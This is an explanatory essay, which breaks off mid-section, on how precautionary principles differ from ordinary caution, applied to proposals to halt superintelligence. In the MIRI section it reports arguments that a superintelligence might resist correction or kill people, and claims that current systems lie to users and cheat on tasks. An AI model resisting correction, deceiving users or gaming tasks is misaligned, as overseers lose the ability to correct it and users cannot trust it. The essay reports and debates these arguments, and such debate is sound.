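# The precautionary principle and ordinary caution about a single dangerous technology

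## What separates a precautionary principle from ordinary caution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules in law and ethics about serious dangers that remain scientifically uncertain. The mildest of these rules forbid delaying protection merely because scientific certainty is lacking, while the strictest treat that lack of certainty as enough to halt an activity. Governments have included versions of the principle in environmental agreements since the 1980s. It now also figures in arguments about stopping particular technologies, including superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

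A person can want a technology stopped without holding a precautionary principle. Felix and Nora both want a certain technology stopped. Felix's reason is that nobody has proved it safe. Nora has listened to the experts and puts the chance of catastrophe, meaning very many deaths or worse, at 10%. Felix needs a precautionary principle, because a missing proof of safety is grounds for a ban only under a rule that makes it so. Nora needs only ordinary caution, which is the care a sensible person or regulator takes over a particular hazard, given how likely and how bad they think it is. Some people who want to stop superintelligence describe their own stance as "normal, sane caution".

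In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) identifies a simple rule behind safety in all hazardous pursuits, including aviation: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A chance of losing a city may deserve considerable thought even if it is so remote that an equal chance of a broken arm would deserve none.

### The three parts of a precautionary rule

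In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel divides precautionary rules into a "tripod" of three parts. The harm condition describes the feared damage, the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of danger is needed before the rule applies, and the recommended precaution is what someone must then do. Steel gives two examples of rules about irreversible harm. One bans any activity that might possibly lead to such harm. The other applies only if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to it, and requires switching to an alternative if a feasible one exists.

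The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that no definition of the principle is universally accepted, and that interpretations differ mainly over the knowledge condition, that is, how much scientific uncertainty may prompt the authorities to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes a formula by the economist Alan Randall that leaves the levels of evidence, threat and remedy open: once the evidence of a danger passes some level E, and the danger itself is graver than some level T, people should respond with a measure stronger than some level R.

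Nora could write her own view in Randall's form. She would set E at considered expert judgement and T at somewhat below a 10% chance of mass death, and few people would find the resulting rule controversial. The three-part form alone therefore does not distinguish a precautionary principle from ordinary caution. The difference lies in how little evidence a rule needs and whether its remedy weakens as the danger becomes less likely.

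### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

Three texts have shaped most of the debate. The best known is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, it bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The declaration does not specify how much evidence makes a threat worth acting on, and it leaves governments free to decline a measure for other reasons, such as cost.

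In January 1998, a meeting of thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators went further. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, without requiring that the harm be serious or irreversible. They also wrote that precautionary measures "should be taken" even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". The network, which convened the meeting, interpreted this as a demand that those responsible for an activity "vouch for its harmlessness". The participants wanted an open and democratic process for examining every alternative, including doing nothing, and did not call for automatic bans.

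The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the most detailed of the three, since officials have to work with it. They may invoke the principle once they have identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure they take must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and must not aim at zero risk. They must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting before they decide, and review the measure as the science develops. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others, and sometimes the right response is to do nothing.

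The Commission also made a distinction similar to the one between Felix and Nora. Scientists who assess risks already build in safety margins. A toxicologist who finds a dose that animals tolerate will usually divide it by 100 before calling it acceptable for people. The Commission called this a "prudential approach" and warned against confusing it with the precautionary principle, which applies only when the data are too poor for such methods. It held that in most cases regulators can find a satisfactory scientific basis for a high level of protection without invoking the principle.

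### Weak and strong versions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, arranges formulations of the principle on a continuum from weak to strong. The Rio text is at the weak end, claiming only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Wingspread is stronger, though how much stronger depends on what the proponent has to show, and to what standard. A declaration from the first European "Seas at Risk" conference goes further, holding that even a small amount of doubt about safety is sufficient to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough. The strongest type in a list that Sunstein takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart prohibits any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm, unless its backers can show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

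Under Sunstein's working definition, a strong precautionary principle requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk must still meet a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility.

Critics commonly object that weak versions of the principle are true but trivial, because no reasonable person waits for certainty. They call strong versions incoherent because regulations carry risks too, so a rule that forbids every plausible serious risk will often forbid the measures meant to reduce those risks. Steel calls this the dilemma objection, and philosophers have developed versions of the principle meant to avoid both problems. The charge of triviality is also slightly overstated, because some people do demand certainty, and the weak principle is a reply to them. Sunstein, who accepts the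 weak versions as a truism, cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps on global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem.

### Risk, uncertainty and the burden of proof

Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves it for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them, as an insurer can with house fires. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, people have no well-founded probabilities. Ignorance is worse still, because people do not know all the possible outcomes.

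When outcomes can be assigned probabilities, one can calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of losing $1,980 is an expected loss of $19.80. Sunstein notes that most people would nevertheless choose a certain loss of $20 over that gamble, and that people buy insurance for the same reason. Ordinary caution therefore usually includes some willingness to pay slightly more than the expected loss to remove a large danger.

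Several writers argue that where probabilities are known, precaution is already "built in" to this arithmetic, because a terrible outcome weighs heavily in the sum even at a small probability. If they are right, Nora can reach her conclusion without a special principle.

Proportionality requires a precaution to match the likelihood and severity of the threat and the cost of the measure. Steel makes this more precise with two tests. The rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it, and among the precautions that pass this test, the less expensive is better. Ordinary caution is proportionate almost by definition. Strong precautionary rules need proportionality as an added requirement, because without it they would impose the same ban for a slight doubt as for a grave danger.

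The burden of proof concerns who must make their case, those who say a technology is dangerous or those who say it is safe, and to what standard. Proposals to reverse the burden usually require proof of safety up to some threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common mistake to think that they demand absolute proof. European law already reverses the burden for medicines, pesticides and food additives, but for most other products, as EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains, consumers have to demonstrate the danger. One argument for placing the burden on producers is that it gives them a reason to investigate the risks, whereas a company that may sell its product until somebody proves harm has an incentive not to.

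Ordinary caution can also lead someone to demand proof of safety. Nora might refuse to let the technology go ahead until its developers have shown that it is safe, because she already has evidence of a large danger. An airline does much the same when it grounds a type of aircraft after a crash until engineers have examined it. Felix demands proof from the start, without any estimate of the danger.

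### A technology that could kill a million people

Suppose a technology would kill a million people if it failed and nobody if it worked. A strong precautionary rule formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed floor. A million deaths is below that floor, so the rule excludes the technology if it has any chance of failing.

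| Chance of failure | Expected deaths | Strong precautionary rule | Ordinary caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | Stop | Go ahead, with routine checks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Stop | Hold back until safeguards cut the chance, unless the benefits are very large |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | Stop | Stop |

The strong rule requires the same response to any probability above zero. That response is hard to defend when the chance of a million deaths is 1 in a billion, because the expected toll is a thousandth of a death and almost anything a society does carries some such chance. Sunstein says that a huge investment against a danger this improbable makes no sense unless the harm would be "truly catastrophic". A million deaths might well qualify, so ordinary caution would still favour a cheap safeguard if one were available, but not a ban.

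The two approaches come closer together when the chance of a million deaths is 1 in 1,000. Sunstein thinks that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, and the expected toll there is one death, compared with 1,000 here. But the table alone can't settle what ordinary caution recommends, because that also depends on what the technology is for. If it would save 50,000 lives, the expected benefit exceeds the expected toll, though many careful people would hesitate to risk a million lives at once and would first try to reduce the chance of disaster.

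When the estimated probability is 1 in 10, Felix and Nora reach the same verdict, but they differ in what would change their minds. If better research lowered the estimate to 1 in a billion, Nora would drop her objection. Felix would also drop his under Stewart's rule, since a well-supported figure that low surely shows that there is no appreciable risk, but he could never drop it under Peterson's rule.

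The table favours ordinary caution by supplying the numbers. Without them, the strong rule still yields the same answer, but Nora has nothing to multiply. Her position depends on her 10% being a real estimate, at least a rough one. If it is only a guess, she is in the same deep uncertainty as Felix, and she would have to borrow a principle like his or argue that rough judgements are good enough to act on.

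### Stopping one branch

Neither Felix nor Nora has to oppose technology in general. A technology branch is one line of development that people can restrict while related work continues. For example, biologists could refrain from making mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and continue the rest of synthetic biology. Ordinary caution tends to produce such restrictions because it judges hazards one at a time. A strong precautionary rule is general, so anyone who uses it against one branch needs to explain why it doesn't also apply to many others.

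*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a detailed proposal by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants superintelligence stopped. They reason much as Nora does. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that accepting such a chance would be wholly inconsistent with how other risks are treated. The nuclear industry, for instance, takes stringent measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The researchers add that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are similarly selective. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they champion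 nuclear energy but oppose superintelligence because it gambles with the whole species.

Under the proposed agreement, states would prohibit any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI systems. States would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

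The restricted branch of AI looks narrower to users than to developers. People could keep using today's systems, but a company that trains new ones would face a limit below the scale it had already reached. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained at about four times the permitted scale. They concede that the agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry. Ordinary caution has to weigh those losses and costs, which grow as the restricted branch widens.

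Campaigners are harder to classify than Felix and Nora. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement, which Scher and colleagues quote, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. That puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread statement did, but a person could sign it for either Felix's reason or Nora's. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invokes the precautionary principle by name in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. If the world could coordinate perfectly, he writes, everyone could apply it and avoid experiments with "a non-trivial risk" of producing an uncontrolled AI of general ability. "Non-trivial" sets a threshold of likelihood, so Bengio's version is much closer to Nora's position than to Felix's.

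## The case for a precautionary principle

Few philosophers defend a rule as blunt as Felix's. Most modern defences narrow the principle in some way to avoid the objection that strong rules often forbid the measures they recommend.

### The paralysis objection

The best-known statement of the objection is *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002), which argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A slow approval process for medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

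Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle would rule out both the old limit on arsenic in American drinking water and a stricter one. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might have caused over 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending on that scale can also cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Low-end estimates are of one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, so the stricter limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse any particular figure, but he considers each of these dangers plausible enough to trigger a strong principle.

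Philosophers have used the same argument against calls, based on dystopian scenarios, to halt research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Suppose the rule is that we must stop anything that could conceivably end in catastrophe. Advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but so could halting the research, if a lethal pandemic arrived and the research would have produced the vaccine. Under the rule, we would then have to both halt the research and not halt it. If we weaken the rule enough to remove the contradiction, the critics say, it no longer supports a halt.

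That argument works against Felix, but it is less convincing as a general verdict because it assumes that any version of the principle must either be triggered by every frightening story or be too weak to restrict anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies along these lines. Most formulations of the principle require a severe danger, and in the historical cases the risks of regulating and of not regulating usually differed greatly.

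### Steel's consistency test

Steel thinks that setting a minimum standard of evidence, which would exclude far-fetched dangers, does not solve the problem, because the dangers of a precaution may meet the same standard. The rule would then both recommend and forbid the precaution. He instead relies on the two proportionality tests already mentioned, which he calls consistency (a rule must not forbid its own precaution) and efficiency (the less burdensome precaution is better).

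To build such a rule, a regulator first chooses a safety target and treats failure to meet it as the harm. She then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives a consistent rule. For catastrophes, Steel favours a fairly undemanding condition. Boyer (2019) reports in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015* that Steel would phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it can lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism.

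Climate policy is Steel's main example. Warming could severely harm many millions of people, which he counts as a catastrophe. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider catastrophic, so his rule recommends the tax without also forbidding it. Pre-emptive war is much harder to justify this way, because war can itself be catastrophic. Steel says the principle could not justify the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 if no version of the principle could consistently recommend it.

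Steel writes about environmental policy, but his tests can also apply to superintelligence. A system far more capable than people could plausibly cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers did not intend, if they could not stop it. A limit on the largest training runs would cost companies money and delay some useful products, but neither loss looks catastrophic. The limit would be harder to justify if states enforced it by threatening to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country, since that could plausibly cause a catastrophe too. The consistency test therefore applies to how states would enforce a limit as well as to whether they should adopt one. The efficiency test would favour the narrowest restriction that met the safety target, such as a cap on training runs rather than an end to all AI research.

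A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel never explains what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. This gap is serious for AI. If advanced systems would cure diseases that kill millions a year, someone could reasonably call a long delay a catastrophe, and the limit on training runs would fail the test. The reviewer also worries about counting the same harm several times, because cautious scientists would write the risk assessment, regulators would apply a cautious rule to it, and the government instructing them would already have decided to favour caution.

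Steel's positive argument for the principle is historical. He finds many cases in which governments responded to serious environmental dangers late, with severe consequences, and few in which they rushed into harmful regulation. In supposed examples of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had done something mild, such as requiring a warning label on products containing saccharin. He expects delay wherever an influential party stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or far away. AI development fits that description well. But Boyer points out that the historical record supports a principle for catastrophes to health and the environment, whereas Steel applies his much more widely. Extending it to superintelligence requires assuming that governments will make the same kind of mistake about a very different kind of danger.

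### When to assume the worst

In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) bases his version of the principle on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024) quotes his example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If you choose A, you either receive $100 or get shot. If you choose B, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B. Sunstein adds that A might be the better choice if you knew that it carried only a 1 in 10 million chance of being shot and that B would almost certainly bring the slap.

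Maximin is a poor rule for general use, because it ignores everything except the worst outcomes. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and recommends maximin only where they hold:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- They care little for any gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they cannot accept.
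- The threats are realistic. This condition is Gardiner's own addition.

Superintelligence easily meets some of these conditions. Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. The threat also seems realistic enough, given how many specialists take it seriously. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

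It is harder to say whether anyone has reliable probabilities. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10% to 25%. These are considered judgements, but there is no record of past superintelligences to check them against. Sunstein asks whether the right figure for horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and implies that nobody has a basis for answering. If he is right, Gardiner's condition holds, but a campaigner who relies on it can't also cite the experts' 10% as a reason to stop. Sunstein also sees a related puzzle in Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic, since anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability.

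The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Those gains would matter a great deal to a patient with an incurable disease. One answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jonathan Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Another is that a ban on superintelligence would leave people with existing AI systems and might only postpone the remaining benefits. The second answer is easier to accept, though it depends on the ban ending once someone shows how to proceed safely.

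Gardiner's rule, in Steel's summary, also requires the precaution to ensure that catastrophe will not happen. A ban that one government could secretly evade doesn't ensure this. The worst outcome is then the same with or without the ban, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the ban, even if it would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%. Anyone who values that reduction is reasoning from probabilities, as Nora does.

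Steel objects more generally that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. When they all hold, many rival rules give the same answer as maximin, so such cases teach us little about what to do when a precaution is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's rule captures our intuitions about precaution even in the central cases. It proposes instead several different precautionary practices taken from navigation.

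Economists have also long objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection makes sense only if people have probabilities to ignore, and under deep uncertainty they have none.

### Risks of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule for a smaller class of dangers. The rule concerns ruin, a loss one can't recover from, as when a gambler loses all his money and can't keep playing. If an activity is suspected of risking global ruin, they would forbid it until its proponents could show with near-certainty that it was safe. They leave dangers that stay local to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

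Part of their argument is about repeated risks. If an activity carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time people do it, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of ruin within those rounds is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Number of rounds | Chance of ruin by the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

If it is reasonable to take the risk once, it seems just as reasonable to take it again, and people who keep reasoning this way will almost certainly be ruined. This assumes that the risk stays the same. If people learned enough from each round to halve the risk in the next, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 1 in 5,000.

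Taleb and colleagues also argue from the size of the loss. They treat a harm that lasts for all future time as infinite. Any non-zero probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so no finite gain can compensate for it. This argument proves too much, because it also implies that a ban would achieve nothing by cutting the chance of ruin from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion, since the expected loss would still be infinite.

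They avoid the worst of this by treating some risks as practically zero. Life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so they think variations of that kind are safe. They answer critics who say a cautious person could never cross the road by pointing out that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everybody else. Both points are sensible, but the first depends on a judgement about probability, which the infinite loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

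Their rule therefore depends heavily on which dangers people classify as global. Taleb and colleagues apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably and crossbreed with wild plants. They would not apply it to small amounts of nuclear power, because they consider the risks local and well studied. Gardiner had also thought maximin suited modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster had made a similar case about nuclear power. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that both examples "look badly out of date".

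Superintelligence is a stronger candidate for causing ruin than modified maize, because the feared outcome is extinction and software can spread very quickly through a connected world. But if Sunstein is right about the crops, their case shows how easily people can apply a rule that requires no probability estimate to the wrong technology.

### One decision or many

The way repeated risks add up is an argument for precautionary rules, but it also creates a difficulty for them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains the difficulty in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, using Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks from AI. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt disaster, like nuclear war. An accumulative risk builds up as people rely on AI throughout the economy, politics and the armed forces, until these connected systems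 are so fragile that a single shock can make them collapse. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which becomes possible after banks have spent years running down their reserves.

With either type of risk, each decision to build or deploy a slightly better system may add very little danger. Drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh argues that a precautionary rule will then support opposite decisions depending on whether it is applied to one system or to the whole series. A minister who considers one new system will see a tiny risk and a large benefit, so the rule will probably support going ahead, but it will probably support caution if she considers the whole series. The principle doesn't specify which she should consider. Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider each system separately, as they have done with decisions that affect the climate.

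Restricting a whole branch of technology removes part of this problem, because states decide in advance to judge the series as a whole rather than each step. States that cap the size of training runs don't have to show that the next run would be dangerous on its own. They still have to decide where to put the cap, even though a run just above it will be hardly more dangerous than one just below.

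### A duty under international law

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They hold that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, and that it now extends beyond the environment to existential risks of any kind. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which they interpret as requiring governments to actively protect people. On this argument, governments may not use scientists' disagreement about how likely extinction is as an excuse for doing nothing.

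Druzin and colleagues say that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is highly probable, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can rule it out. Their argument requires only that the risk is not zero. This knowledge condition is very easy to meet, and by itself it supports only a modest remedy. A non-zero chance of extinction might oblige a government to monitor AI developers and require safety tests. Justifying a ban would take either more evidence of danger or a much stricter rule, such as the one Taleb and colleagues propose. The legal premise is also open to challenge, since Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours.

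A higher threshold has a different problem, which is that it can be hard to tell what meets it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a precautionary principle for the welfare of AI systems, under which people would take fairly cheap measures to prevent suffering in any AI that has a significant probability of being sentient. We can't apply this principle to an AI with confidence unless we can say with confidence whether its probability of being sentient is significant. Bengio's threshold of a "non-trivial risk" has the same problem, because somebody has to judge what is trivial.

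### When experts can give a number

Sunstein, for all his criticism, is willing to consider a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which would urge governments to take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks. In general he thinks maximin is a terrible idea for regulators, because it is likely to make people worse off. But Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, lists four conditions under which he finds it attractive:

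1. The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating it may still make sense in terms of expected value.
3. The probabilities have a "fat tail", in which very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, a possibility that the economist Martin Weitzman made prominent in the debate over climate change.
4. There is deep uncertainty.

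Sunstein notes that conventional cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating a worst case that is very bad and not improbable. If Nora's experts are right that superintelligence carries a 10% chance of human extinction, the expected toll is around 800 million lives. She can weigh that against the benefits without a special principle. So people who say they are not applying the precautionary principle to superintelligence can be right, if the estimate is credible.

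The estimate doesn't have to be precise. Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where people know only that a probability lies within some range, and he shows that knowing the range is often sufficient. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without knowing the exact figure. Nora could argue the same way from a minimum probability. If the chance of extinction is at least 5%, she may not need to know whether it is 10% or 40%.

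A special principle is more useful when there is no credible range of probabilities. Sunstein would then ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by eliminating it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would require a ban, which seems foolish when society could easily bear the loss. If the possible loss were extinction and the possible gain were a slightly better search engine, a ban would be easy to defend.

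Superintelligence is a hard case because the possible loss and the possible gain are both enormous. Sunstein warns against giving up what he calls "miracles", and points out that a society that spent its resources on eliminating every uncertain catastrophe might have none left for dangers it knew to be likely. He offers no simple rule for the hardest cases, but he thinks strong protective measures, including against AI, are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions.

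Ordinary caution and a principle for deep uncertainty both give little support to a ban if experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are credible but very low and the technology's benefits are large. A rule like that of Taleb and colleagues would still forbid the technology, but only because it treats the possible loss as infinite.

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a less extreme way to give disasters extra weight. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she argues that even people who agree on all the probabilities can reasonably disagree about how much the worse outcomes should count. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 10% chance of a loss worth 50, and going without it is worth 0. Its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4, so a person who maximises expected value would use it. One of Buchak's examples of a cautious weighting squares the probability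 of the better outcome and gives the rest of the weight to the worse one. The gain then gets a weight of 0.81 and the loss 0.19, and the total is 8.1 − 9.5 = −1.4. A person who weighs risks this way would reject the technology, but would accept it if the gain were large enough.

Buchak thinks that when we choose for other people and don't know their attitude to risk, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to future generations, who will live with the effects of present policies on the climate. They will also live with the results of AI policy. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that this kind of caution supports the precautionary principle better than a lack of reliable probabilities does. If she is right, defenders of the principle can accept that experts can estimate the danger, and their disagreement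 with Nora is about how much weight to give a disaster whose probability they both accept.

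## The case that ordinary caution is enough to stop one technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think superintelligence will probably kill everyone, so their argument needs neither a rule for deep uncertainty nor extra weight on disasters. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their book, they write that they don't advocate the precautionary principle, red tape or overregulation, and that they aren't warning of a fringe risk "just to be on the safe side". They expect AI development on its present course to kill everyone "with high probability". They want humanity to build superintelligence someday, once people understand it far better.

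MIRI likewise calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Scher and colleagues, who work there, summarise the reasons. An automated process, rather than an engineer, shapes an AI system's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what the system is aiming at, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. People can correct a weak system that has the wrong aims, but a superintelligence might resist correction, and might kill people to stop them building a rival or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues add that in late 2025 developers still could not reliably stop their systems from lying to users or cheating on tasks, which ought to be much easier problems.

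Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs only ordinary caution to want a halt. If engineers say a bridge will probably collapse, a council can close it without appealing to the precautionary principle. Most specialists are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, though, so it matters how much of the case still holds if disaster is less likely.

### Whose lives a gamble puts at risk

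Yudkowsky and Soares publicly support nuclear energy and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say AI is different because of its "scope". They distinguish gambling with your own life from gambling with your customers' lives, and both from gambling with the lives of bystanders or the whole species.

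Yudkowsky and Soares are permissive along most of this scale. If a "mad invention" endangers only customers who understand and accept the dangers, they would let those customers decide. They would not give bystanders a veto, even though bystanders have not agreed to the risk. They think London was right to burn coal to industrialise, even though the smoke caused a lot of lung cancer, because industry raised living standards for everyone.

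The London example shows that they accept that some people may die from a risk they never agreed to, if the gain to everyone is large enough. That reasoning fails when the whole species is at stake, because nobody would be left to enjoy the gain or to learn from the mistake, as Londoners did when they eventually cleaned up their air.

The scope of the possible harm isn't enough on its own to justify a ban, however. If it were, a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction would justify one, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be committed to the kind of strict precautionary rule they reject. They therefore add that the field is "woefully immature" and that the odds of winning the gamble are awful.

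### How low the odds could be

Scher and colleagues share this pessimism, but their case for a halt, like Nora's, needs only a 10% chance of extinction.

Under Price's rule, people may ignore a disaster only if it is extremely unlikely, so a less than even chance of disaster can be enough to stop a technology. He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned managers that a seal failure could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, they argued for hours for a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first but gave way when NASA officials objected. Under Price's rule, the engineers did not have to show that the shuttle would probably explode. NASA's managers said they aimed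 for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100, which still meant that a launch would very likely succeed.

For AI, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. Nora's 10% is a million times higher. Even if the experts had exaggerated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be a thousand times Price's limit.

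The comparison between a flight and the first superintelligence is loose, because only the flight is a routine event. The rule also becomes absurdly strict if the acceptable probability must fall in proportion to the number of deaths. A 1 in 10 million chance of an air accident that kills 200 people is an expected toll of 0.00002 deaths. To keep the same expected toll for 8 billion people, the chance of extinction could be no more than 1 in 400 trillion, and nobody could show that a powerful new technology met that standard. Nora doesn't need a limit anywhere near that low, since a 10% chance of extinction is far above any plausible limit.

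A larger gap in the argument is that Price's rule is for deciding which dangers to take seriously, and a serious danger does not always call for a ban. For AI, Price himself makes the modest recommendation that an inclusive community of experts work on its near and distant risks together. Ordinary caution normally means looking for the mildest remedy that will work, as the Thiokol engineers did when they asked for a delay rather than an end to space flight.

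To conclude from a 10% risk that the technology should be halted, Nora must also believe that nothing milder would work. Scher and colleagues argue that regulators can't require developers to use a safe method when nobody knows of one. They also think that defences would lag behind at least one catastrophically dangerous new technology. Someone could accept the 10% risk but reject these claims, for instance because they think developers will learn enough from each system to make the next one safe.

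The harm from waiting matters too. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he argues that people who wait can still build superhuman AI later, once they judge it safe enough, whereas people who build it too early are very unlikely to be able to go back. He also thinks that weaker or more specialised systems would provide nearly all the benefits people really want. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If Aguirre is wrong about the benefits, many people could die because of the wait, and those deaths would be irreversible too. That would matter a good deal to Nora but hardly at all to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they don't expect anyone to survive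 to receive the benefits.

### Declining a technology

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) responds to the view, common even among people who fear superintelligence, that a halt is hopeless or extreme. She argues that societies turn down valuable technologies all the time, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also largely avoided genetically altering people, without any explicit agreement.

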